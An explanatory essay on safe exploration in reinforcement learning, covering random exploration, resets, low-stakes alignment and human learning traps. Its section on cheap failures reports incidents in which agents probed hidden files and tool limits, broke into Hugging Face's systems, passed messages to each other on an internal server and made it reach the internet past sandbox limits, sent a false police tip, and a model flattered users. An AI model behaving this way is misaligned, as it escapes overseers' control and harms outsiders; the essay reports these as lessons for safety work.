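# Safe exploration: training agents in environments where failures are cheap

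## How learning agents explore, and what it costs when they fail

Safe exploration is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving a score for the results. Nobody gives the program the right answers, so it has to find out which actions score well by trying some whose results it does not yet know. Researchers call this *exploration*. Some of what the program tries will go wrong. Safe exploration means keeping the harm done during learning within a stated limit.

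How much an agent's failures matter depends on where it learns. A chess program can lose a million practice games without harming anyone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) introduces the subject with the example of a drone, which cannot crash thousands of times in the real world while it learns to fly. Engineers therefore do much of the training in settings where failures do little damage, such as simulators that restart after every crash.

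### A robot on a ledge

Bista describes reinforcement learning as a loop between a learner, called the *agent*, and its *environment*, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step, the agent observes the environment's current *state* and picks an *action*. The environment then returns a *reward*, which is a single number, and moves to a new state.

Suppose a walking robot has to cross a ledge ten steps long. The state is the number of steps it has taken. At every step, the robot has four ways of placing its foot. Three move it one step forward and differ only in how much battery they use, so the trainer gives them rewards of −1, −2 and −3. The fourth makes the robot step over the edge and fall, for a reward of −100. Reaching the far end earns an extra 50. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the robot falls or reaches the far end. Between episodes, the trainer puts the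 robot back at the start, which is called a *reset*.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting: it gives, for every state, the probability of each action. The agent is looking for the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards from now on, each multiplied by a power of a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the discount factor keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end and makes early rewards count for more than late ones. On the ledge, the best policy uses the lowest-penalty safe placement ten times. With γ = 1, its return is 50 − 10 = 40. With γ = 0.9, its return is only about 13, mostly because the reward of 50 at the far end is discounted to about 19.

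A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the rewards and the discount factor. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same five components. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The ledge satisfies this if a given placement at step six always has the same result. If the motors overheated after several fast steps, the trainer would have to add their temperature to the state.

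A robot given this whole description, including the numbers, could work out the best policy without moving. Reinforcement learning is for the usual case, where the robot has to discover the numbers by walking.

### Exploring at random

Suppose the robot's first successful crossing uses the placement that takes three units of battery. The robot could repeat that placement forever, but it would waste 20 units on every crossing. Using what it has already learned in this way is called *exploitation*. To find the better placement, the robot must try others, and one of them makes it fall.

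The simplest rule for balancing exploitation and exploration is *epsilon-greedy* exploration. With probability 1 − ε, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated return. With probability ε, it picks one at random from all available actions. Murphy points out that the agent therefore always has a probability of at least ε divided by the number of actions of choosing any given action, however badly that action has turned out before.

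If ε is 0.1, even a robot with perfect knowledge of the ledge chooses the fatal placement with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025 at each step. It survives each step with probability 0.975 and all ten with probability 0.975¹⁰, or about 0.776, so it falls in about 22% of its crossings. That is over 2,000 falls in 10,000 practice crossings. These falls hardly matter in software, but any one of them would ruin a real robot.

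Raising the penalty, even from −100 to minus a million, would not make the robot fall less often, because the random draw does not depend on the estimates. Lowering ε makes falls rarer but slows learning by the same factor. With ε at 0.01, the robot falls in about 2.5% of crossings, but at any given position it tries each placement it does not favour only about once in 400 visits, instead of once in 40.

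A common refinement, which Murphy also mentions, is to start with a high ε and shrink it towards zero. This removes a lot of waste. If a placement always has the same result, a robot that keeps a separate record for each position needs only one fall at each of the ten positions to learn what the fourth placement does. Ten falls teach it everything there is to know about falling, and the other two thousand teach it nothing. (In practice a trainer rarely knows when the learning is complete, and where results vary by chance one try is not enough.)

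The ten falls that remain would still ruin ten machines. A robot that could apply what it learned at one position to the next might fall only once. To avoid falling at all, it would have to know something about edges before it started. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) argue more generally in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that safe exploration is almost impossible without a prior model of the environment, because the agent can learn which moves are unsafe only by making them.

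Less crude exploration rules change the pattern of falls, but the robot still has to fall to learn. *Boltzmann exploration* gives each action a probability that rises with its estimated reward. Murphy compares it with epsilon-greedy on a choice between two actions, setting ε to 0.1 and the Boltzmann rule's temperature, which controls randomness, to 1. When the estimates are 1 and 9, epsilon-greedy picks the worse action 5% of the time and the Boltzmann rule practically never does. When they are 4.9 and 5.1, the Boltzmann rule picks the worse action 45% of the time. On the ledge, a robot using the Boltzmann rule would almost stop falling once its estimated reward for stepping off was low enough, but it would have to fall to learn that estimate. A rule that treats untried actions as promising until shown otherwise would be worse at the start, because the robot would deliberately step off the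 edge once at every position.

Some learners do allow for their own randomness. In a well-known teaching example, an agent crosses a grid with a cliff along one side, losing 1 point per move and 100 for going over, with ε at 0.1. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates what each action would be worth if the agent acted perfectly afterwards. It therefore learns the shortest route, along the cliff edge, and its random moves occasionally send it over. Sarsa, another algorithm, estimates what each action is worth given how the agent actually behaves, including its random moves. It learns a longer route away from the edge and scores better during training. This helps where a longer route exists, but the ledge has none. Sarsa also has to learn about the cliff before it can avoid it.

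### How safe exploration got its name in AI safety

Researchers had worked on these difficulties for years before they became part of AI safety. Kushwaha and colleagues recount that a 2015 survey by García and Fernández sorted the methods into those that change what the agent optimises and those that change how it explores. In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and four colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley brought the problem to a wider audience with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They named five practical problems behind accidents in machine learning, including safe exploration, which they thought was arguably the most studied of the five.

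Amodei and colleagues used the running example of a robot that cleans offices. It should experiment with ways of mopping, but not with putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Even if the designers specify exactly the right objective, the robot can cause harm because of what it has not learned yet. They observed that the damage in an Atari game is limited to lost points, while a bad action outside games can destroy the agent or leave it in a state it cannot get out of. They noted that epsilon-greedy exploration makes no attempt to avoid such actions, and that more sophisticated methods could do greater harm, since following a bad plan consistently for a long time can be worse than making a few random mistakes.

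Engineers at the time often dealt with this by hard-coding precautions. For example, a robot helicopter that flew too close to the ground would switch from its learned policy to a fixed routine for gaining height. Amodei and colleagues accepted that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. They thought it hopeless for an agent running a power grid. But they still thought it possible to predict which actions are dangerous. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer.

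Amodei and colleagues listed six directions for research. One was to change the objective so that the agent, for example, optimises its worst case or accepts less reward on average in exchange for less variation. In 2016 these methods had yet to be tested with deep neural networks. A second was to start from expert demonstrations, which might remove the need for exploration or at least keep it close to a known good policy. Another was simulated exploration, which moves the trial and error into software. They expected that some exploration in the real world would always be necessary, because no simulator reproduces a complicated situation perfectly, but they hoped an agent might learn about danger in simulation and then act more cautiously outside it.

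The other three directions protect the agent while it explores in the real world. *Bounded exploration* lets the agent explore freely inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable. A quadcopter high above the ground, for example, can make mistakes because someone has time to rescue it. With a *trusted policy* and a model of the environment, the agent can go further and try any action the trusted policy could recover from, such as a dive it can pull out of in time. *Human oversight* means checking risky actions with a person. Amodei and colleagues note that an agent may explore too often or too fast for anyone to check, so it has to judge which actions are worth asking about, and it needs something safe to do while it waits.

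Experience with self-driving cars has revealed a less technical difficulty. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) re-examines two accidents that the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. Uber's self-driving unit had an oversight function, but its staff rarely used it. The board gave the cause as an "inadequate safety culture". A remedy that relies on human attention is only as good as that attention, and no learning algorithm will fix an organisation whose staff are inattentive.

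Ten years later, the problem is still open. Kushwaha and colleagues cite the 2016 paper as one reason to study it, and Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that safe exploration "remains a fundamental challenge" that limits the use of these agents in the real world. Some researchers have also made the requirement stricter. Yang and colleagues require every policy the agent uses during training to be safe, as well as the final one, so a robot that falls ten times before learning to cross the ledge perfectly would not meet their standard.

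### Four answers

Most of what researchers now do about the problem falls under one of four answers, and many real systems combine them.

Training an agent in simulation prevents its failures from causing damage, though it doesn't make them less frequent. For example, a robot can fall from a simulated ledge two thousand times before the trainer uses the finished policy on a real one. How well this works depends on how closely the simulated ledge resembles the real one in the ways that matter for the task.

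A trainer can instead let the robot learn on the real ledge and limit the harm from its failures. The limit may apply to the average over many crossings, which researchers express by adding costs to the Markov decision process and capping their expected total. Or it may apply to every step, and then something has to block the fourth placement before the foot moves.

The robot can also ask for help. A person, or an older policy known to be reliable, can answer its requests or take over when it reaches something unfamiliar. This helps most when a failure is a trap, a situation in which no later action can restore what was lost.

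Finally, the robot can learn without exploring, from records of crossings that people or other machines have already made. But if nobody in the records ever used the placement that takes one unit of battery, the robot cannot learn from them that this placement uses the least. A related approach lets the agent keep acting, but only in ways already known to be safe. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) presents such a method, in which the agent gathers experience under a policy built from a working controller or from safe data, so that it never enters an unsafe state while learning. The paper acknowledges that keeping to safe states may limit how well the agent can perform.

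According to Yang and colleagues, an agent with a faithful simulator or a very large dataset can learn beforehand, so it doesn't need safe exploration. But they argue that in robotics and driving, perfect simulators are rare and task-specific data is scarce, so the agent has to keep learning in the real world, near the limits of what it knows to be safe.

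## What makes a failure cheap

A failure is cheap when it does little damage to people, property or the trainer. Whether a trainer can let an agent fail depends on this damage, not on the *penalty*, which is the number in the reward that steers the learner. When a simulated robot steps off a ledge, for example, it may lose 100 points, but no machine breaks. Raising the penalty to a million points would not make the fall do any damage.

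### Penalties and costs

Engineers often try to match the penalty for a failure to the harm it does. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes how people who train robots assign negative rewards to dangerous states so that the robot learns to avoid them. This works for simple tasks, but a complicated task needs many rules, and the rules have exceptions. For example, a robot should avoid hitting itself, except when it is clapping. If nobody has written a rule for a danger, the robot receives no penalty for the harm that results.

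A failure can harm the trainer without harming outsiders, or the reverse. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) built a small robot arm that moves a cube between a table and a tray. In its first ten-minute session, failed attempts took up 242 of the 434 seconds that the arm spent running its policies. The experimenters lost time and wore out their motors a little, but nobody else was harmed.

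An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how the three quantities can differ. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents had started searching for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools during training, which reinforced this behaviour instead of penalising it. On July 4, heavy agent activity knocked out one of OpenAI's own servers, which was a loss to the trainer. Later that month, agents harmed an outsider by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents received no penalty for the break-in because it happened during an evaluation, which scores a model without training it.

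### Four conditions

A trainer can tell in advance that failures will be cheap if the trainer can reverse them, their size is limited, their effects stay inside the environment, and someone notices them.

Being able to reverse the damage from a failure matters because trial and error takes many trials, and permanent damage adds up. If each fall leaves a small permanent scratch on a robot's camera, the robot will be blind after five hundred falls.

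A reversible failure can still be too expensive. For example, an engineer can rebuild a wrecked robot to its original specification, but only with enough money. A low average cost among the failures seen so far doesn't rule out an expensive one later. If 999 failures cost $1 each and one costs $1 million, a trainer who has seen the first few hundred will probably expect the next to cost $1, while the true average is about $1,001. The trainer needs an upper limit on both the cost of the worst failure and the number of failures, since the total cost can be as high as the product of the two.

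Containment matters because trainers can restore only what they control. Reloading a saved copy of a virtual computer removes every file the agent created there, but it does not recall an email the agent sent. Trainers also can no longer limit the damage, because it depends on who reads the email and what they do.

A person or a monitoring program also has to notice the failure, or nobody will reverse it and the agent may repeat it. In late July 2026 Anthropic reviewed records of its models' hacking evaluations and found incidents going back to April. Failures can be hard to notice even with one cube and one camera. Telrandhe and Sharma had to correct their detector three times. A cube resting in the tray could appear to be outside it, a cube in mid-air could appear to be inside it, and the arm hid the tray at the moment of release.

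### Low stakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, put a related idea into mathematical form in *low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if a handful of decisions makes little difference, and only average behaviour matters over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. This definition rules out AI systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, since a few such decisions could do permanent harm.

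In the formal version, a system makes T decisions in a row. Let U[t](y) be the expected utility if the system gives output y at step t and is *aligned* at every later step, meaning roughly that it acts as people would want. Let ρ be a ceiling on how much the choice of a single output can change U. The *latency* k measures how long the system takes to learn from a decision: by step t + k, the trainer can have trained it on everything up to step t. The goal is a total utility within

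O(ρk√T)

of an aligned system's, where O means "up to a constant factor".

Suppose a bad decision costs at most $1, the latency is 100 decisions and the constant is 1. Over a million decisions, the shortfall is then at most 1 × 100 × 1,000 = $100,000, or 10 cents per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is at most $1 million, or one cent per decision. The average loss shrinks towards zero as the system keeps learning. But if one decision can cost $1 million, the system can do ρk = $100 million of damage before the first retraining has any effect, and the upper limit on the shortfall over the first million decisions rises to $100 billion.

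Christiano's claim is that in a low-stakes setting, a good objective and continual retraining are enough. The trainer does not have to foresee unusual situations. When the inputs change, the system does badly for a while, the trainer trains it on the new cases, and it recovers. Because U[t] assumes good behaviour at all later steps, the total shortfall is simply the sum of the losses at each step,

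Σ (U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t])),

where y* is the aligned system's output and y is the actual one. Mathematicians who study online learning already have bounds for sums like this. If the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped), ordinary gradient descent keeps the sum below a limit that grows with √T. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and Christiano gives reasons to expect similar behaviour from them, but no proof. Christiano also concedes that nobody can compute U exactly, because some decisions take years to show whether they were right.

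Low stakes and cheap failure overlap. The limit on the size of a failure appears as ρ, and k is larger when failures are noticed slowly. No symbol represents reversibility. A broken cup is a permanent loss, but it can fall within ρ because it is small. Harm to outsiders counts toward ρ only if it counts toward U.

The low-stakes setting deliberately leaves out abrupt, irreversible catastrophes. Christiano divides alignment into the low-stakes problem and the problem of handling catastrophes, and starts with the first because he can define it precisely. He thinks AI could still do harm when stakes are low. Even in a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days, things could go badly wrong if people did not understand the steps. Retraining would help little, since nobody would know which decisions to mark as bad.

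### Resets

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that resetting the environment after each episode takes no effort. A simulator can do this by overwriting some numbers, but with a real robot, someone might have to walk over and put a cube back. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* (2021) describes how experimenters have set up extra sensors, scripted movements and even additional robots to handle resets. It also shows that algorithms designed for episodic training do much worse without them. Eysenbach and colleagues argue that learning on many real tasks is held up by pauses in data collection while the robot waits for a person.

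Telrandhe and Sharma reduced the waiting by giving their arm one policy to put the cube in the tray and another to take it out again. Over five later sessions totalling 51 minutes, the robot still spent about a quarter of its time returning to its starting pose and waiting for the detector. The researchers had not originally planned this return, but without it the placing policy failed all five times, because every demonstration it had learned from began in that pose.

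They also compared two rules for calling a person. Under the simpler one, the robot asked for help only when the cube was out of reach, and each success took 2.3 seconds of human time. Under the other, it also asked after two failures in a row, and each success took 10.4 seconds. The rule was not the main reason for the higher figure, because most of that time was spent on cubes the arm had knocked out of reach, including one repair that took 130 seconds. The figures come from one hobby arm whose policies were not learning at the time, and five sessions are too few to rank the rules, but they do show that a harmless failure can still take up a person's time.

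*Leave no Trace* had already gone further by having the agent learn to reset itself. The agent trains a *forward policy*, which attempts the task, and a *reset policy*, which earns reward for returning to roughly the starting state. Before the forward policy takes an action a in state s, the program checks Q_reset(s, a), the estimated return the reset policy could still earn after that action. If the estimate is below a threshold, Q_min, the program performs an *early abort*, canceling the action and handing control to the reset policy.

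If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, Q_reset is the probability of success. A threshold of 0.4 blocks any action that leaves less than a 40% chance of a successful reset. As the reset policy improves, it can return from more places, so the forward policy can explore further. If the reset policy fails N times in a row, the program treats the state as irreversible and requests a *hard reset*, which a person has to do on a real robot.

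Eysenbach and colleagues tested this entirely in simulation:

- In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task.
- An arm pushing a puck learned more slowly than under standard training, but reached the same reward with half as many hard resets.
- A running robot on a clifftop needed about a tenth as many hard resets and ended with a substantially higher reward. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that it spent less of its training time stuck after falls.

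Allowing more reset attempts saves human effort. On the puck task, going from one attempt to four cut hard resets by a further factor of 2.5, but it also lowered the reward by up to a quarter. The method also needs several estimates of Q_reset, because a single one can be badly wrong about unfamiliar states. With only one, the puck-pushing agent failed to learn and still needed many hard resets. Most of the experiments used 20 estimates.

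Another experiment showed that resets matter even when nothing can go wrong. An agent trained without hard resets had to swing a ball into a cup. With only a forward policy, it kept the ball in the cup after catching it, because that earned the maximum reward, so it never learned to catch a ball hanging below the cup. Adding a reset policy that took the ball out gave the agent the practice it needed.

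The method does not prevent the first fall, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge. They also count every hard reset as equally bad, though breaking a wine glass does more harm than pushing a block out of reach. The reset policy can respond only to what it observes, so an agent that sent an email and then restored its own computer to its starting state would count as successfully reset, even though the email had still been sent.

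Later researchers applied the approach to real robots. In one task in *Don't Start From Scratch* (2022), a robot alternated between forward and reset controllers every 20 steps and received an outside reset only every 400 steps. A few manual resets were still necessary because the robot could not recover from some states by itself. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) reports a system that learned from camera images on four real manipulation tasks without repeated resets.

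### Hard cases

Failures can be cheap in the real world as well as in simulations, which are the usual example. Failing to pick up a real cube from a table has almost no consequences. A game engine easily meets all four conditions: the trainer can reload a saved state, a lost game does no damage, the effects stay in the program's memory, and the software can record every collision. The trainer still pays for computing time. Whether the game resembles the real world affects what the agent learns, but not how cheap its failures are.

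A driverless car on a closed track is a mixed case. The fence keeps the public safe, and the engineers will certainly notice a crash. With nobody on board, the damage is limited to the price of the car and whatever it hits. But a crash can't be undone the way a lost game can. Buying another car is a kind of reset, which the company can repeat only as often as its budget allows. If there is a test driver in the car, a failure is cheap only when it is too mild to injure the driver.

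Training an agent on stored data causes no new failures, because whoever collected the data has already dealt with the failures recorded in it. New failures begin when the agent is deployed, and how much harm they do depends on where it is used.

Small trials limit harm by exposing fewer people, but they help only if they reveal the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. A trial that measures whether users like the replies is poorly suited to catching flattery. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down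 ratings to the training reward, which probably made the problem worse, since the model may have been rewarded for flattery.

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and started withdrawing it on April 28. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them had sent only one message a week, four days would have produced about 285 million replies. Christiano's latency k counts decisions, so here it ran to hundreds of millions. A typical reply may have mattered very little, but one to a person in a mental health crisis could matter a great deal. Restoring the old model fixed the model but did not undo anything users had done on the updated model's advice.

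An agent on live websites is not contained. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, when they found it marked as spam. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this kind of case as minimal. That is true, but Anthropic had no control over whether the police followed up the tip, so the minimal harm in this case does not limit how much harm a similar failure could do. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), 9 of 43 test runs with internet access led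 to actions that affected real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the tests, no longer allows such access by default.

The hardest case is an agent that becomes more capable while working in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. A limit on the damage an agent can do holds only up to some level of ability, and training raises the agent's ability. For some tasks, OpenAI switched off internet access in its sandboxes but let the agents install software through an internal server, which could download packages from the internet. This is safe if an agent can only install packages. But by late May 2026, OpenAI's agents had worked out how to leave each other messages on the server and make it send requests to the internet for them. One OpenAI team saw some of this at the time, but the leaders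 who dealt with the server's failure in July did not know how significant it was.

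## The argument that learners need cheap failures

Cheap failures save the trainer money and protect other people. Research in psychology and organisation theory suggests another benefit, which is that a learner who can afford to fail ends up knowing more. The argument has four steps:

1. A learner avoids an option that has hurt it.
2. It learns nothing more about an option it avoids.
3. If the bad result was only bad luck, the learner never finds out.
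4. So learners for whom failure is expensive end up with worse beliefs, and they act worse as a result.

### The hot stove effect

The *hot stove effect* is named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. People and organisations often seem to dislike risk and change, which researchers usually attribute to character. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, explored the alternative explanation that this dislike comes from how they learn. A risky option sometimes turns out badly even if it is good on average, and a learner who then drops it will go on thinking it is bad.

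As Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, a learner who picks what looks good and avoids what looks bad will correct its overestimates but not its underestimates. It keeps choosing an option it overrates and soon gets worse results than it expected, but it avoids an option it underrates, so it gets no new results that could correct the estimate.

Suppose a risky option gains 3 points with probability 0.6 and loses 3 with probability 0.4, while a safe option always gives 0. The risky option is better because it gains 0.6 points per trial on average. A learner without this information starts with the risky option and switches permanently to the safe one as soon as its running total is negative.

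Let r be the probability that the total ever falls 3 points below its starting level. With probability 0.4, this happens on the first trial. With probability 0.6, the total rises by 3 instead, and then it has to fall by 3 twice, which has probability r². So

r = 0.4 + 0.6r²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. Because the total rises on average, it is not certain to fall below its starting level, so the answer is 2/3 (0.4/0.6). Two in three learners therefore abandon the better option, and about three quarters of those do so within three trials. Each learner who abandons it has lost only 3 points. More trials would not help these learners, because they no longer try the risky option.

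If the learner instead gets 20 free trials of the risky option and judges it by the total at the end, that total will be negative only if it wins nine times or fewer, which has a probability of about 13%. With 100 free trials, the probability of a negative total is below 2%. This learner fails eight times on average in 20 trials, more than the one that quits early, but it keeps learning.

A learner can still learn from trials that lose it points. If each trial wins or loses 3 points and the learner quits when it is 15 points behind, its total has to drop by five steps before it quits, and the probability of that is (2/3)⁵, or about 13% again. But if each trial wins or loses 15 points, a loss on the first trial makes it quit, and the error rate goes back to two thirds. So whether a failure is small enough to learn from depends on how much the learner can lose before it quits.

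Quitting early can still be sensible when most risky options are bad. If the option wins only 40% of the time, the learner that quits at the first negative total is certain to quit and loses 3 points. Twenty trials at full stakes would lose it 12 points on average. A learner that loses a lot from each failure may therefore have some false beliefs and still be better off than if it had tested everything.

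### Learning traps in people

People also generalise from a bad experience. Someone who has one bad meal at an Indonesian restaurant may avoid all of them. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) define a *learning trap* as a false belief that survives even extensive experience. They studied such traps in computer simulations and then in people.

Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) describe the game in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* Players see cartoon bees that differ in four features, such as spots or stripes and two legs or six. They can avoid a bee or approach it to collect honey. Approaching a friendly bee earns 1 point, and approaching a dangerous one loses 3. Only two of the features matter, and a bee is dangerous only if it has a particular combination of them, such as spots and six legs. A quarter of the bees are dangerous.

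A player stung by a spotted bee may decide that all spotted bees are dangerous. This rule prevents every sting, but the player earns only 8 of a possible 12 points from 16 bees. The player never approaches another spotted bee, so nothing contradicts the rule.

In *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024), players of a game chose which bees to approach and tried to learn the rule that predicted which were friendly. When they saw results only for the bees they approached, about 20% learned the correct rule and about another 45% relied on a single feature. When the game also revealed whether avoided bees were friendly, most players learned the correct rule. This is good evidence that avoidance sustains false beliefs. It doesn't show that reducing the penalty for failure would help, because players in both groups lost 3 points per sting.

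Rich and Gureckis tried several remedies for learning traps, including giving each bee unique features, adding chance to the outcomes and hiding some of the features. Hayes, Young and colleagues report in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* that none of these made traps less common, and some made it harder to learn anything.

Changing the payoffs did help. Li and colleagues had some of their 215 participants play a version in which three quarters of the bees took away 1 point and the rest gave 3. The odds of learning the correct rule rather than a one-feature rule were eight times as high as in the original version. They think this is because losses attract attention, but there may be a simpler explanation. In the new version, a player who relies on one feature is now too optimistic and approaches eight of the 16 bees. Half of those sting, which corrects the mistake. Since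 the losses became both smaller and more frequent, the experiment can't show that their small size made the difference.

*Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske) more directly tested the cost of exploring. Participants recommended members of four invented groups for 20 kinds of jobs and earned a point for each success. All the groups were equally good. In the first experiment, with 1,310 participants, people who made their own choices kept sending the same groups to the same kinds of jobs. They came to believe that the groups differed in competence and trustworthiness, more so than people who watched someone hire at random.

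In a second experiment, with 807 participants, Bai and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to explore. They paid a bonus for diverse hiring, made some groups unavailable at random, or lowered every group's success rate. All three made hiring more even and weakened the false beliefs, though the effect on beliefs was smaller. The downside of exploring in this game was passing over a group that had already done well. Lowering the success rate made failures more common, but it also gave people less reason to stay with a familiar group. So people can stop exploring because they already have something that works, even if no failure has hurt them badly.

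### Childhood as a time to explore

Gopnik (2020) argues in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* that humans evolved a long, protected childhood because it lets them explore widely before they have to focus on results. Other animals show a similar pattern, and they also play and are drawn to new things. In *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, Gopnik describes childhood as a "high-temperature search", a search with a lot of randomness, as in Boltzmann exploration. Engineers do something similar when they start training with a high ε and shrink it later.

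In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) compared children with adults in a simpler version of the bee game. Players saw 16 blocks, one at a time, and chose whether to put each on a machine. A good block earned children a sticker and adults a star worth two cents, while a bad block lost them two stickers or stars. Only one combination of colour and pattern, such as white stripes, was bad. Of the 42 adults in the first experiment, 10% learned the correct rule and 69% learned a rule based on one feature.

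In a later experiment, 64 children and 45 adults played under nearly the same conditions. For each of the first four blocks, they also guessed, before seeing any result, whether it was good.

| | Ages 4–5 | Ages 6–7 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of good blocks tried | 89% | 77% | 70% |
| Probability of trying a block they expected to be bad | 76% | 29% | 6% |
| Average stickers or stars at the end | 8.75 | 10.53 | 11.16 |

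The children's guesses were much like the adults', but the children often tried blocks they expected to lose on. The odds of learning the correct rule rather than a one-feature rule were about ten times as high for the youngest group as for adults. Age made no further difference once Liquin and Gopnik controlled for how many blocks each person had tried.

The researchers confirmed this by choosing which types of block each player tested. Some players tested all four types, as young children tend to do, and others tested only three. The correct rule was learned by 59% of children and 43% of adults who tested all four, but by only 16% of children and 6% of adults who tested three. The difference between the age groups was not statistically significant. The adults in the earlier experiments could have learned the rule, but most of them had not collected the evidence for it.

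These results support the idea that learners who accept more failures learn more. They don't show that cheap failures make people explore, because participants of every age lost two stickers or stars for a bad block. Liquin and Gopnik think it unlikely that young children care less about stickers than adults do about stars. They find it more plausible that children enjoy setting off the machine, which would partly make up for the stickers they lose.

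The youngest children also finished with the fewest stickers, even though they understood the game best. This was partly because the stickers they lost by exploring counted against them in a game of only 16 blocks. But they also made poor use of what they knew. In the experiment with chosen evidence, the researchers taught everyone a rule and then let them play again. The children still tried 57% of the bad blocks, compared with 7% for the adults. These results fit Gopnik's view that children explore first and benefit in adulthood, but the experiments did not follow any child that far. The children's advantage in understanding was also no longer statistically significant when the players had to judge blocks of a new colour.

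### Agents that learn to do nothing

A program can also learn to avoid a task that it could do well, especially if its trainer sets a large penalty for failure. Suppose the walking robot from the first section can decline to cross the ledge, which ends the episode with a reward of 0. If it never made random moves, crossing would earn it 40. But with ε at 0.1 it falls in about 22% of its crossings. If the penalty for a fall is P points and γ is 1, the average return from starting to cross is about

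29.4 − 0.224P

The 29.4 is what the robot earns on average for reaching the far end, minus the battery it uses. With the original penalty of 100, crossing is worth about 7 points, so the robot should cross, but with any penalty above about 132 it does better to stay where it is. With a penalty of 1,000, crossing is worth −194, so a Sarsa learner, which takes its own random moves into account, will learn not to cross.

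When the robot had to cross, a higher penalty did not reduce its falls. Now that it can choose not to cross, a high enough penalty prevents nearly all falls, but also nearly all crossings.

The robot's estimate is correct as long as it keeps making random moves. The hot stove effect begins when the trainer lowers ε. With ε at 0.01 and a penalty of 1,000, crossing is worth about 14 points, so the robot should start crossing again. But its estimate is still −194, and it can update that estimate only by crossing. It starts to cross only when a random choice makes it, about once in 200 episodes, so it may keep refusing to cross for a long time. If ε falls to zero before the estimate recovers, the robot will never cross again.

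All of this can happen in a simulator, because the penalty, not the damage, makes the robot passive. Reducing the damage from failures is therefore not enough to make an agent explore. The trainer also has to choose a penalty that leaves the task worth attempting.

Even a program that explores deliberately can form false beliefs while trying to earn rewards. Bai and colleagues simulated their hiring game with agents that used *Thompson sampling*, a method that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. Every group succeeded 90% of the time, and the agents had no prejudices or memory limits, but over 40 hires they still favoured some groups. Their final estimates of the groups also differed far more than those of agents that hired at random. Like the human players, they held back from exploring because it meant giving up reward, not because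 it brought a penalty. Adding a bonus for rarely tried options, like those used in curiosity research, made their choices more even.

A trainer has more control over a program's exploration than a teacher has over a person's. The trainer can force the program to try neglected actions, or train one policy on experience another collected. It is easy to force a simulated robot to keep crossing, but each forced crossing might wreck a real one.

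### Learning without failing

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a learner gets no more information about what it avoids. Someone who has stopped eating at Indonesian restaurants can still notice that a friend keeps going to one.

Budiono and colleagues tested this with players who had already fallen into the trap in the bee game. Some of them kept playing while seeing a partner's choices, but not the partner's results. In one experiment, the partner was a program that followed the correct rule. A third of the 25 players who saw its choices learned the rule, but none of the 19 who continued alone did. In another experiment, players also read a description of their partner's rule, and 80% of those with a correct partner escaped.

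Even a partner who uses the wrong rule can help. When Budiono and colleagues paired trapped players with a partner who relied on the other relevant feature, and described that partner's rule to them, over 30% worked out the correct rule. Hayes and colleagues described no rules and got similar results, perhaps because their players watched a whole series of decisions at once, which makes the pattern easier to see. Nearly 40% of trapped players escaped after watching someone use the correct rule, and around 30% after watching someone make a different mistake. Learning from mistaken partners matters for tasks that nobody has mastered, where a learner has no expert to copy.

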